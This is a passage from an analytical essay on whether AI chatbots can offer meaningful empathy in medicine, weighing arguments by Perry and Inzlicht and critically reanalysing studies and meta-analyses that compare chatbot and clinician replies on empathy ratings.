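Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, brought the same dispute to language models in a short 2023 article, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote its main claims to dispute them. Perry observes that people receive a model's empathy well until they learn that it came from a model. She gives two reasons for the change: nobody is sharing their pain or joy, and a model's empathy "entails no emotional or time cost".

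*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which Perry co-wrote, sets out more fully the argument that empathy is meaningful because it takes effort. Empathising is tiring, and people often avoid it when they can. Their capacity for it is limited, and they tend to reserve it for those close to them. So when someone does empathise, the recipient learns that she matters to that person. A model has no such limit and would respond with the same enthusiasm to anyone, so she cannot learn from its sympathetic reply that she matters.

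Perry's claim about shared feeling is easier to challenge than the argument about effort, at least in medicine. Howcroft and colleagues reply that the claim holds models to a stronger standard than health care usually applies to people, since therapeutic empathy doesn't require shared feeling. Their reply doesn't answer the argument about effort, because attending to someone can take effort whether or not you share their emotion.

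The argument from effort faces a different problem in a clinic. Doctors are supposed to attend to whoever is next on the list, so a patient who receives sympathy learns little about whether she is special to the doctor. She may still learn that the doctor used some limited energy on her when a brisker consultation was possible. That is a weaker message than Perry's "unique importance", though many patients would presumably still value it.

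Tagesson and Stenseke argue that empathy doesn't have to be scarce to be worth having. They cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group. They argue that the people hugged would hardly find the hug less genuine if they learned about this belief. That is a guess about the recipients, and a hug still takes up a person's time even if they believe empathy is unlimited. Their more interesting suggestion is an algorithm tuned to one person, which treats that person as more important than anyone else. This would remove the complaint that a model responds to everybody alike. But a company could sell such an algorithm to every customer, and nobody would have chosen one customer over another. Some people may not mind, since, as they note, users already develop strong feelings for AI companions.

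Perry has since given a better account of why effort matters. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that empathy changes what the recipient expects about closeness and future commitment, and that it does this less well when it is low-effort, automated or outsourced. A friend who sits up with you tonight will probably help you next month too. The psychologist Desmond Ong says similarly in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that empathy builds a relationship, so that later "if I need help, I can turn to you." ChatGPT will also be available next month, but the user doesn't learn that from its sympathy. Perry's conference abstract *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026) reports experiments in which perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

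*Why care resists coding* argues that care in medicine belongs to a relationship in which the clinician is answerable to the patient, and that a model has no such role. This objection doesn't depend on how recipients react. It applies mainly to systems that replace clinicians in dealing with patients. A doctor who uses a model to draft a message and remains responsible for what it says is still answerable to the patient.

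### Inzlicht's argument from benefit

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) sets aside the question of whether models have empathy. It argues, roughly, that people who perceive empathy benefit from feeling understood and cared for, and that models are good at expressing empathy, so they could improve people's lives whether or not they have it.

Inzlicht and colleagues consider it dishonest and manipulative to hide from users that a model is replying, so the conclusion depends on users still benefiting when they know. They compare chatbots to fictional characters, who can move people who know the characters don't exist. They also cite research in which people disclosed more to virtual agents than to humans, because they worried less about being judged, and felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as in a person. The comparison with fiction is only partly reassuring,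 because viewers who cry over a character don't usually expect the character to care about them.

Models might have advantages as a source of sympathy. In informal trials by Inzlicht and colleagues, ChatGPT kept expressing empathy and didn't favour one group over another. These trials tested only one chatbot, so they are weak evidence that models in general are impartial. Inzlicht and colleagues also warn that people who get used to constant empathy may come to find their friends' empathy stingy, and that unconditional sympathy can encourage someone who is treating others badly.

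*In praise of* calls it an open empirical question whether people feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make the effort, as Perry claims. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Perry can accept that a lonely person feels better after a chat with a model at two in the morning, and Inzlicht can accept that the same words from a friend would have done more good. Their later review with Ong and Amit Goldenberg, *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), finds that people rate models' language as more empathic than humans' but rate a text lower when they believe a model wrote it. A smaller benefit may still be worth having, particularly if the alternative is no reply, but experiments are needed to establish how small it is and for whom.

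In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, compares empathic AI to a placebo and argues that even clear benefits may not justify adopting it. A doctor who passes off a sugar pill as a drug may relieve the patient's pain and still wrong her. That worry is strongest when a clinic conceals the model's involvement, a practice Inzlicht and colleagues also condemn, and weaker when the user opened the chatbot herself.

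*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) takes a middle position, arguing that developers should ask which of the capacities associated with empathy a particular use requires, rather than look for "true" empathy. This seems right for designing a product, but it doesn't settle whether the system cares about the person using it.

### Two doctors

A doctor at the end of a long clinic may feel nothing except a wish to go home when a patient tells her that his mother has died. She can still say, "I'm so sorry. How have you been sleeping?" Howick writes that at least a third of GPs worldwide report burnout, so such a doctor need not be unusual.

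Inzlicht judges empathy by whether the patient feels understood, and this patient may well. Perry's two reasons lead to opposite conclusions. The doctor shares none of his grief, so by that standard her empathy is as hollow as ChatGPT's. But her words took effort. *The influence of personal and environmental factors on professionalism in medical education* describes the energy that doctors can devote to emotional labour as finite, and she has used some of what she had left on him. Judged by effort, her sentence could be worth more than the same sentence from a rested colleague to whom sympathy comes easily. It is worth less if she has said it so often that it no longer takes any effort, even though the patient hears the same words in each case.

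The second doctor can't stop thinking about a patient's worry. He stays an hour after his shift to check her scan again, then writes, "Scan clear. Stop the tablets." He is empathic in the everyday sense but not in the therapeutic sense, because he hasn't communicated any understanding of how she feels. By Inzlicht's argument, there is no expressed empathy here to benefit her, although the extra check might do more for her health than a kind paragraph would.

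Perry's position is ambiguous here. If empathy is valuable because someone chose to attend even though it took effort, the doctor's two lines have that value. If it is valuable because of what the recipient learns, they don't, unless she notices that he wrote at nine in the evening or has known him for twenty years. *Empathy as a predictive signal* suggests the second reading, since a signal can't change the expectations of someone who never receives it. Tagesson and Stenseke are closer to the first. They say a parent's empathy doesn't lose its value just because the child fails to recognise it as genuine.

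A panel that read only the text would score the exhausted doctor high and the curt one low. Both scores would be correct as judgements of display. Ratings by the patients would also show how they received the words. But neither kind of rating can show what the doctors felt. The woman with the cat would probably have given her clinician full marks as she left, and far fewer if she had heard him laugh, but his feelings during the consultation would have been the same.

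The forum physicians in the 2023 study had volunteered their time, which is close to the kind of sacrifice that Perry values, but the blinded raters could not give them credit for it. The physicians' low scores and ChatGPT's high scores are evidence of how much empathy their replies displayed, but not of whether either cared.

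## The studies that compare models with clinicians

Those physicians had answered questions on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members. Anyone can post a medical question there, and moderators check the credentials of members who say they are health professionals. Ayers and colleagues used the forum partly because they couldn't give ChatGPT messages from a clinic, since it did not then comply with US medical privacy law. Removing identifying details from the messages might have changed the questions.

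The researchers randomly drew 195 questions from October 2022 that a verified physician had answered. If a question had two such answers, they kept only the first. In late December, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted each question into a new session and saved the reply. They used GPT-3.5 and did not instruct it to be kind.

Five clinicians who co-wrote the article did the rating. They worked in fields such as paediatrics, oncology and infectious disease, and each exchange was rated by three of them. A rater read the question and both replies, chose the better reply, rated the quality of the information in each, and only then rated empathy. Raters preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 comparisons. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a split of 55 to 45.

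This order makes a halo effect more likely, because a rater who has just picked one reply as better may then score it higher on everything that follows, perhaps without noticing. Quality and empathy scores correlated at 0.59 among the physicians' replies. A halo effect would produce such a correlation, but so would some doctors taking more care and writing replies that are both more informative and kinder.

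The raters did distinguish information quality from empathy, though. One person had hit their head on a metal bar while running, and the physician replied with a list of symptoms that would mean they should go to an emergency room. The raters scored this reply slightly higher than ChatGPT's for the quality of its information (4.67 against 4.33) but much lower for empathy (2.33 against 4.67). All three still preferred ChatGPT's reply.

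Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that using coauthors as raters could have biased the scores despite the blinding. They also hadn't piloted or validated their scales. The wording of the empathy item, "empathy or bedside manner", is also a problem, because a doctor who is calm, polite and unhurried has a good bedside manner even if he hasn't understood what the patient is afraid of.

### What an SMD of 0.87 means

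For their 2025 review, Howcroft and colleagues searched seven databases, found 987 records and kept 15 studies. They included only studies that compared a chatbot with health professionals using material from real patients, and excluded those with questions invented by researchers. The pooled standardized mean difference was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

To turn an SMD into a probability, suppose that the chatbot's scores and the clinicians' scores both follow bell curves with standard deviation σ, and that the chatbot's average is 0.87σ higher. Take one reply at random from each group and subtract the clinician's score from the chatbot's. These differences also follow a bell curve. Their average is 0.87σ, and their standard deviation is √2 × σ, because the variances of independent quantities add up (σ² + σ² = 2σ²). The chatbot's reply scores higher whenever the difference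 is above zero, and the probability of that is

Φ(0.87 / √2) = Φ(0.615) ≈ 0.73

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The ends of the confidence interval give 65% and 80%. A clinician's reply would be rated more empathic in about 27% of pairs. The 73% describes pairs of replies, so it doesn't mean that 73% of patients would find a chatbot more empathic than their doctor.

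Howcroft and colleagues also describe 0.87 as roughly two points on a ten-point scale. Converting an SMD to points requires multiplying it by the standard deviation of the scores, so this assumes a standard deviation of about 2.3 (2 / 0.87). With a standard deviation of 1.5, the same SMD would be 1.3 points. The assumption is plausible. In a study of questions about lupus, raters used a scale from 0 to 10, and a gap of 0.46 points corresponded to an SMD of 0.23. That implies a standard deviation of about 2, at which 0.87 would equal 1.7 points.

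SMDs also depend on how researchers combine raters' scores. Ayers and colleagues averaged three scores for each reply, which cancels out some of the disagreement between raters. The averages therefore vary less than the individual scores do, and dividing the gap by their smaller standard deviation gives a larger SMD. If any two raters' scores correlated at 0.5, the same gap of 1.5 points would give an SMD of about 1.6 for individual scores, instead of 1.9 for the averages.

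### Fifteen studies and one average

The table gives the 13 SMDs that Howcroft and colleagues pooled, with the last column calculated as above.

| Who wrote the human replies | Subject | SMD | Chance that the chatbot's reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient relations officers | Complaints | 2.08 | 93% |
| Physicians on r/AskDocs | General questions | 1.91 | 91% |
| Specialists on a German question site | General questions | 1.44 | 85% |
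| Physicians on an online forum | Laboratory results | 1.44 | 85% |
| Surgeons | Thyroid conditions | 1.42 | 84% |
| Mental health professionals on social media | Mental health | 0.97 | 75% |
| Plastic surgeons and advanced-practice providers | Breast reconstruction | 0.83 | 72% |
| Physicians | Autism | 0.80 | 71% |
| Reception nurses | Outpatient queries | 0.79 | 71% |
| Clinicians and staff answering their own patients | Internal medicine | 0.48 | 63% |
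| Rheumatologists | Lupus | 0.23 | 56% |
| Neurologists | Multiple sclerosis | 0.15 | 54% |
| Dermatologists answering their own patients | Skin conditions | −0.99 | 24% |

An estimated 97% of the variation between results (the I² statistic) reflects real differences between studies rather than chance in which replies they sampled. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it is much too narrow to forecast the next study's result. The prediction interval, which gives the range for that result, runs from about −0.4 to 2.2 when calculated from the individual results. Another study of this kind would have roughly a nine in ten chance of favouring the chatbot, but the size of the advantage could vary widely.

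All 13 results come from ChatGPT, four of them from GPT-3.5 and nine from GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old, so the average describes chatbots from late 2022 to 2024 rather than current ones. GPT-4 had a larger average advantage (1.03) than GPT-3.5 (0.51), but that difference could be due to chance.

Howcroft and colleagues judged nine of the studies to be at moderate risk of bias, six at serious risk, and none at low risk. Most of the studies relied on a single question that the researchers had written themselves.

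The one study with a validated measure gave CARE to people with multiple sclerosis and found an advantage for ChatGPT of 1.38 points. CARE scores span 40 points, so this is about a third of a point on a ten-point scale, the smallest of the positive results. The study does not establish that better questionnaires make the advantage disappear, because participants rated replies to only four emails and CARE's developers designed it for patients who had been in the consultation. But it gives little support for the large effects found in other studies.

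The only randomised trial among the 15 compared a version of GPT-3.5 under human supervision with reception nurses at a hospital reception in China. Patients spoke their questions and heard the model's answers as speech. Observers, rather than the patients, later rated the model's empathy from a transcript.

### A second review with a larger average

Richter and colleagues obtained an SMD of 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.60. Three of the four studies behind it (on multiple sclerosis, autism and the German question site) are also in the earlier review, so the two results are not independent. In the fourth, on inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT and the gastroenterologists scored almost identically, at 3.98 and 3.95 out of 5.

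The two reviews' figures are hard to reconcile. The three studies they share have an average SMD of 0.80 in the table above. Richter and colleagues report that their pooled figure rises to about 1.25 without the bowel disease study, which should leave the same three results. They estimated some missing standard deviations, which may explain part of the difference. Elsewhere in the article, they list the four pooled studies differently, with the r/AskDocs study in place of the one on bowel disease. They also used no formal tool to assess bias. For these reasons, the other review's 0.87 deserves more weight than their 1.02.

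The results of individual studies are more useful than their average. In the bowel disease study, raters found ChatGPT less empathic than the specialists in excerpts from multi-turn consultations. In the autism study, evaluators preferred the physicians' replies 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9% of the time, even though ChatGPT scored higher on empathy. They rated the physicians' replies as slightly more useful.

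### The dermatologists

Perhaps dermatologists are unusually kind, but the designs of the two studies in which they came out ahead suggest other explanations.

One study compared dermatologists with Med-PaLM 2, a Google model for medical questions, in live text chats. To measure empathy, coders counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion. The dermatologists used more of this language overall, although Med-PaLM 2 expressed compassion more often. The researchers pointed out that nobody had prompted the model to be empathic. The lack of prompting can't fully explain the result, since according to Howcroft and colleagues, nobody had prompted ChatGPT to be empathic in the other studies either. But developers had trained ChatGPT for general conversation, which may have mattered.

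In the other study, dermatologists replied to their own patients and could consult their records. Physicians rated the dermatologists' replies as more empathic than GPT-3.5's. Raters who weren't physicians also rated the dermatologists' replies higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Among the 15 studies, only the one on internal medicine also had clinicians replying to their own patients, and its SMD was 0.48. The simple average of these two results is about −0.25, compared with 1.10 for the other eleven in the table. Two studies can't establish much, especially as they differ in specialty and in the version of ChatGPT. Still, we would expect this difference if knowing a patient changes how a doctor writes to her. A doctor who knows her can mention her clear biopsy and the wedding she is about to attend, which a stranger on a forum wouldn't know about.

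### Which clinicians the chatbot has to beat

In the autism study, *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, ChatGPT's average empathy score was 3.64 out of 5, almost the same as in the r/AskDocs study. The physicians averaged 3.13, about a point more than the forum volunteers. The gap was therefore 0.5 points instead of 1.5, almost entirely because the physicians scored higher. The similarity of the chatbot scores is partly a coincidence, because the studies used different languages, raters, scale wordings and versions of ChatGPT. In the autism study, 62.3% of ChatGPT's ratings and 43.5% of the physicians' were 4 or higher, a ratio of about 1.4, so the famous ratio of ten to one from the r/AskDocs study clearly depends on which physicians are in the comparison.

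Dentists show the same thing within a single study. For *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists* (2025), 50 patients rated answers by ChatGPT and by dentists with different amounts of experience on a four-point scale. On how to prevent tooth decay, ChatGPT scored 3.04, dentists with less than two years' experience scored 3.06, and those with more than five years' scored 1.46. A researcher who had recruited only the youngest dentists would have reported a tie on that question, and one who had recruited only the oldest would have reported a rout. (ChatGPT beat all three groups on some other questions, such as what root canal treatment is.)

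Physicians who volunteer on Reddit are a particularly weak standard of comparison. They have no medical record to consult, and a quarter of their replies in the 2023 study had 17 words or fewer. The people asking may also be unusual. Howcroft and colleagues note that such forums often attract people in desperate circumstances who struggle to get timely care.

Volunteering can't explain everything, though. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024) took 100 questions from a German platform that connects patients with a panel of specialists. Patients who rated the replies gave the specialists an average of 2.70 and GPT-4 4.18, even though the researchers had asked GPT-4 to write as if it were a physician.

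Seven of the 15 studies took their questions from clinics' emails and message logs. These questions are closer to ordinary care than forum posts are. But in most of the seven studies, the clinicians who replied did not know the patient and could not look anything up, so they had to hedge and had nothing personal to mention.

The chatbots and clinicians also worked under different time constraints. Chatbots answer in seconds, so their advantage is that they can add another sympathetic paragraph in almost no extra time, rather than that they have unlimited time, as Howick writes. Ayers and colleagues cite an estimate that each electronic message adds 2.3 minutes to a clinician's work. A physician who types 40 words a minute would need more than five minutes to write a reply as long as ChatGPT's average, not counting the time to read the question. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*,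 physicians' forum replies came across as more hurried than the chatbot's, and the physicians probably were in a hurry when they wrote them.

Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on its purpose. A health service that wants to know which replies its patients would find warmer should use replies from hurried doctors, because its own doctors are in a hurry. Someone who wants to know whether doctors are less capable of expressing empathy should pay them to spend ten minutes on each reply. Howick's headline, that AI is beating doctors at empathy, sounds like an answer to the second question, but his article goes on to blame paperwork and burnout, which suggests that he means the first.

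Written messages leave out tone of voice and body language, but Howcroft and colleagues point out that practitioners increasingly communicate with patients purely in text, so the results are relevant at least to that kind of care. This is a good answer to the objection about body language, since a patient who writes to her clinic through its website can't see her doctor either. But it doesn't justify the choice of comparison replies, because she may well be writing to a doctor who has treated her for years.

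Several later studies are closer to her situation, and in them the chatbot's advantage is small or absent:

- *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025) used messages from people with cancer. On questions about patient education, a panel of patients gave physicians and the chatbot the same median empathy score, 4 out of 5, with more of the physicians' scores towards the top.
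- *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* (2025) found that health professionals judged a GPT model's replies comparable in empathy to the ones that providers had actually sent.
- *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026) concerned end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Health professionals gave an empathy score of 4 or more to about 43% of the physicians' explanations and 42% of the model's. For drafts that a model wrote and a physician revised, the figure was 85%.

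None of these results proves that doctors and models are equally good. In the intensive care study, one analysis put the model ahead by 0.12 points, just short of statistical significance, though an advantage that small would not have drawn press coverage in 2023. The revised drafts also scored higher than either the doctors or the model did alone, which makes it harder to treat the comparison as a contest.

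### Newer models, live conversation and video

Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, repeated much of the 2023 design with newer models. They collected the 50 most recent health questions from r/AskDocs on a day in June 2025, and the most popular reply to each from a member tagged as a physician. They put the same questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four doctors from the research team judged every reply on ten qualities, including empathy.

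The physicians' replies again scored lower than the models' on empathy and every other quality except the use of references. Raters agreed that Gemini's reply was empathic in more than 90% of their ratings, while GPT-5 fell short of that share and scored significantly lower than Gemini. A newer model therefore doesn't necessarily sound more empathic than its competitors.

Cornelisse and colleagues say they included the Reddit replies as examples of what people can find online, not as a benchmark of physicians' performance. Most coverage of the 2023 study did not make this distinction. Researchers still use public websites because they are convenient. For example, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) took the 100 physician-answered questions in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* from a public telehealth site.

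A single reply to a single message leaves out most of what happens in a consultation, where a doctor can ask what is worrying the patient and respond to the answer. *Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whole conversations, though with the autumn 2023 version of GPT-4. Twelve volunteers played patients with conditions such as malaria and acute asthma, and each had one consultation with ChatGPT and one with a doctor. Everyone typed, and a moderator relayed the messages, correcting the doctors' typing errors and slowing ChatGPT's replies to a human pace.

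A professor of emergency medicine read the transcripts and gave ChatGPT an average of 4.50 for empathy and the doctors 1.75. That is an SMD of about 4.3, twice the largest in the table above. The simulated patients rated how far each consultation had eased their concerns. They gave ChatGPT 4.33 and the doctors 3.58, a much smaller difference, with an SMD of about 0.9. Much of the larger difference may reflect one professor's taste. The setting probably also put the doctors at a disadvantage, since emergency physicians don't usually treat people by typing to them through a third person.

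The best evidence on speech comes from AMIE, a Google research system for medical conversations. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), AMIE took patients' histories in text chats and left the medical advice to a supervising physician. Clinicians in the control groups worked under the same restriction, which is unusual for doctors. Actors playing the patients rated AMIE higher for showing empathy.

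*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) then compared AMIE with primary care physicians in video consultations. On a five-point scale, patient actors' empathy ratings averaged about 4.0 for AMIE and 3.8 for the physicians (0.76 and 0.69 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47), and the two were also close on politeness, listening and putting the patient at ease.

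When doctors could speak and be seen, the gap was about 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 on Reddit. The physicians' average was more than a point and a half higher than that of the forum volunteers. Different people rated them in a very different setting, so we can't attribute the difference to video alone. In the same study, a text version of AMIE scored 0.70, slightly below the video version and level with the physicians, so the result doesn't show that AMIE is worse on video than in writing. The simplest reading is that primary care doctors with a patient in front of them express much more empathy than doctors who write a quick reply to a stranger.

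*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE in a primary care clinic with real patients instead of actors. The patients tended to rate their experience lower than actors had in earlier studies, and their trust in the system was consistently lower. The researchers suggest that simulated consultations may have fundamental limitations for testing such systems. Actors may also have rated the physicians on video too generously, and only patients who had consulted both AMIE and a physician could show by how much.

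## What in a written reply raises its empathy score

If raters give ChatGPT's reply a 4 for empathy and a physician's a 2, researchers can look for what caused the difference by coding what the replies contain, or by changing one thing about a reply and checking whether the ratings change. Mollie Ruben, Danielle Blanch-Hartigan and Judith Hall did both in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, using replies that Ayers and colleagues had collected.

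The researchers drew 65 of the 195 questions at random, after excluding the 12 in which the reply asked for more information. They independently varied who had actually written the reply and who they said had written it. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and gave five ratings from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | ChatGPT's reply, label "physician" | ChatGPT's reply, label "chatbot" | Physician's reply, label "physician" | Physician's reply, label "chatbot" |
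|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy or bedside manner | 3.65 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Quality of information | 4.19 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| Would like a doctor to respond this way | 3.86 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 2.60 |
| Trust | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| How good the reply was | 4.05 | 3.66 | 2.95 | 2.78 |

Averaged over the two labels, ChatGPT's replies scored 1.02 points higher for empathy than the physicians'. The label "physician" added 0.30 points on average, and it helped both kinds of reply by a similar amount. So the text mattered about three times as much as the label.

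The article also reports a preliminary comparison of the same replies in which the gap was only 0.65 points (3.25 against 2.60), and it is unclear why the two gaps differ. The effect size for that comparison, a Cohen's d of 0.56, isn't directly comparable with the 0.87 in the review by Howcroft and colleagues, because Ruben and colleagues divided the gap by the standard deviation of the differences between paired replies. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores themselves, about 0.78, gives 0.83.

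The result for the label is less secure than the result for the text. The researchers recruited 2,484 people online and kept 1,454, dropping anyone who failed an attention check, couldn't summarise the question, or couldn't recall who had supposedly written the reply. Of those kept, 978 had seen the label "physician" and only 476 the label "chatbot". If the two groups started out equal, the researchers kept about 79% of the physician group and 38% of the chatbot group. Perhaps many people missed the word "chatbot" or didn't believe it.

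Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but dropping people for how they responded to a label can make the groups differ. The 476 readers who remained under the "chatbot" label may be unusually attentive, or have unusually strong opinions about chatbots. This problem mostly doesn't affect the comparison between ChatGPT's text and the physicians', because similar numbers of readers remained for both under each label (475 and 503 for "physician", 246 and 230 for "chatbot").

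### Thirteen features of the replies

Eleven research assistants graded the replies for 13 features on a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present), with five or six assistants grading each reply. They didn't know that a chatbot had written any of the replies. In the table, d again uses the standard deviation of the differences between paired replies.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | d |
|---|---|---|---|
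| Personalised or active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured reply | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
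| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |

The largest difference was that the physicians seemed hurried. ChatGPT's next biggest advantages were in signs of attention and thoroughness. Validation and reassurance, which most people would think of first as empathic language, differed less. The coders considered both how often a feature occurred and how strong it was, so a reply four times as long had more chances to score on nearly everything. A short reply may also seem hurried because it is short.

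Ruben and colleagues then grouped features that tend to occur together into components, and used these to predict the participants' empathy ratings. The components explained 62% of the variance in ratings of the physicians' replies but 22% for ChatGPT's. In both cases, replies were rated higher if they were "relationship-oriented", a component that includes validation, reassurance, praise and active listening. The physicians' replies were also rated higher if they were structured, and ChatGPT's if they seemed unhurried and collaborative.

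The same features may predict ratings of ChatGPT's replies less well than ratings of the physicians' replies partly because there was less variation to predict. Among participants who saw the label "physician", the ratings of ChatGPT's replies had about half the variance of the ratings of the physicians' replies. Each reply had only about 11 raters, so chance differences in who rated it would account for a larger share of the smaller variance, and no feature of the text can explain those differences. ChatGPT's replies were also nearly all unhurried and nearly all encouraged follow-up, so those features could do little to distinguish one reply from another. Lack of variation can't be the full explanation, though, because validation varied more among ChatGPT's replies than among the physicians'. The coding is decent evidence about why some physicians' replies seem warmer than others, but weaker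 evidence about what people like in ChatGPT's.

### Does the empathy item measure anything of its own?

ChatGPT's text raised all five ratings, by between 0.82 points (trust) and 1.02 (empathy). The physician label also raised all five, by between about 0.2 (quality) and 0.36 (trust). ChatGPT's replies may really have been better in five ways, or a halo effect may have raised all five ratings at once.

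Participants gave the same text a higher score for "the quality of information provided" when they thought a physician had written it. This may be reasonable, because a reader who can't check a medical claim has some reason to trust it more if it comes from a physician. But it means the score reflects who readers think wrote the reply as well as the reply itself.

If the empathy item measures something distinct, empathy ratings should sometimes differ between replies when the other ratings don't, and in two studies they did. In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (Chen, Parsa and colleagues, 2024), six cancer and palliative care specialists rated replies to 200 questions from r/AskDocs. GPT-3.5 scored 3.31 for medical accuracy and the physicians scored 3.16, not a significant difference. For empathy, GPT-3.5 scored 3.17 and the physicians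 scored 2.43.

In the second study, *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions* (Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues, 2024), plastic surgeons graded accuracy and medical students graded empathy. ChatGPT and the clinicians scored about the same on accuracy (4.5 and 4.3), but ChatGPT scored higher on empathy (2.9 against 2.0). Because different people gave the two grades, a surgeon's high opinion of an answer can't have raised its empathy grade.

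Better medical answers therefore don't fully explain the empathy gap, but something else the students liked, such as polish or politeness, still could. The specialists in the study by Chen and colleagues also rated emotional and cognitive empathy separately, and the two scores were nearly identical whoever wrote the reply: 2.36 and 2.46 for the physicians, and 3.22 for both with GPT-4. This suggests that we can't learn much from a single empathy score about which kind of empathy raters noticed. A sharper test would be to add correct but unemotional paragraphs to a reply, like the imagined ones on the chemistry of bleach, but none of these studies included one.

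### How much of the gap is length?

ChatGPT's replies are usually longer than clinicians', so length is another possible explanation for their higher empathy scores. Yong, Tung and colleagues (2024) provide the most useful numbers in *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution*. They collected 19 complaints that patients had emailed to a hospital in Singapore and the replies from its patient relations officers. They then asked GPT-4 to act as a patient relations manager and answer the same complaints in at most 250 words, or 350 for complex cases. Finally, 188 people, most of them health care workers, rated both replies to every complaint on ten-point scales.

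The median empathy score was 8 for ChatGPT and 4 for the officers. ChatGPT's replies averaged 238 words and the officers' 76. Across all the replies, each extra word went with an extra 0.019 points of empathy, and with 0.015 to 0.017 points on the other three scales. Taken at face value, length could account for

(238 − 76) × 0.019 ≈ 3.1 points

of the four-point gap in empathy, or about three-quarters of it.

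But this calculation is partly circular. Suppose every ChatGPT reply had 238 words and scored 8, and every officer's reply had 76 words and scored 4. A line through these points would rise by 4/162, or about 0.025 points per word, and length would appear to explain the entire gap. The line would be the same if raters didn't care about length and preferred ChatGPT's style. Separating the two explanations requires comparing replies of different lengths by the same author.

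When Yong and colleagues did this, longer replies by the officers still scored higher, but length made no significant difference among ChatGPT's replies (P = 0.33 for empathy). With authorship in the model, they estimated that word count accounted for 0.77 points of ChatGPT's advantage in quality, 0.71 in satisfaction and 0.68 in appropriateness. The medians differed by three points on each of these scales, so length accounted for about a quarter of the gap, rather than the 80% or 90% that the simple calculation would give. They don't report an estimate for empathy. The method also assumes that an extra word has the same effect on scores for the officers and ChatGPT, which their own results cast doubt on.

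Yong and colleagues suggest that a satisfactory reply has a minimum length, beyond which more words add little. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* found a similar pattern. Longer clinician replies were associated with greater satisfaction (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), but the association for AI replies was weaker and not significant (0.10). The AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' 254, so almost all the AI replies would have exceeded any such minimum.

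This is plausible, but a significant effect for people and a nonsignificant one for the model is weaker evidence than it sounds. The coefficients of 0.23 and 0.10 don't differ significantly from each other. The complaints study had only 19 ChatGPT replies, the word limit kept them fairly similar in length, and their scores were already near the top of the scale, so a modest effect of length would be hard to detect.

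One officer did write a long letter, of 195 words. It outscored the other officers' letters, but six ChatGPT replies of about the same length outscored it. A single letter is weak evidence, particularly as this one answered the only complaint that directly alleged medical negligence. The two letters officers wrote about disrespectful staff also reached a median of 6 for empathy, and one of them, which Yong and colleagues print in full, has only about 90 words.

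### Limiting the length of the chatbot's replies

Making the replies equally long from the start is better. Chen and colleagues told three chatbots to keep to a limit of 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to the limit, but Anthropic's Claude went well over it.

| Author | Average words | Average empathy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 2.43 |
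| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.62 |

GPT-3.5's replies still scored 0.74 points higher than the physicians' when they were only 11 words longer on average. In the 2023 study, which used the same forum and the same model, its replies were four times as long as the physicians' and scored 1.50 points higher. Length would account for about half of that original gap if the two studies were otherwise alike, but the later one used only questions about cancer and had different raters.

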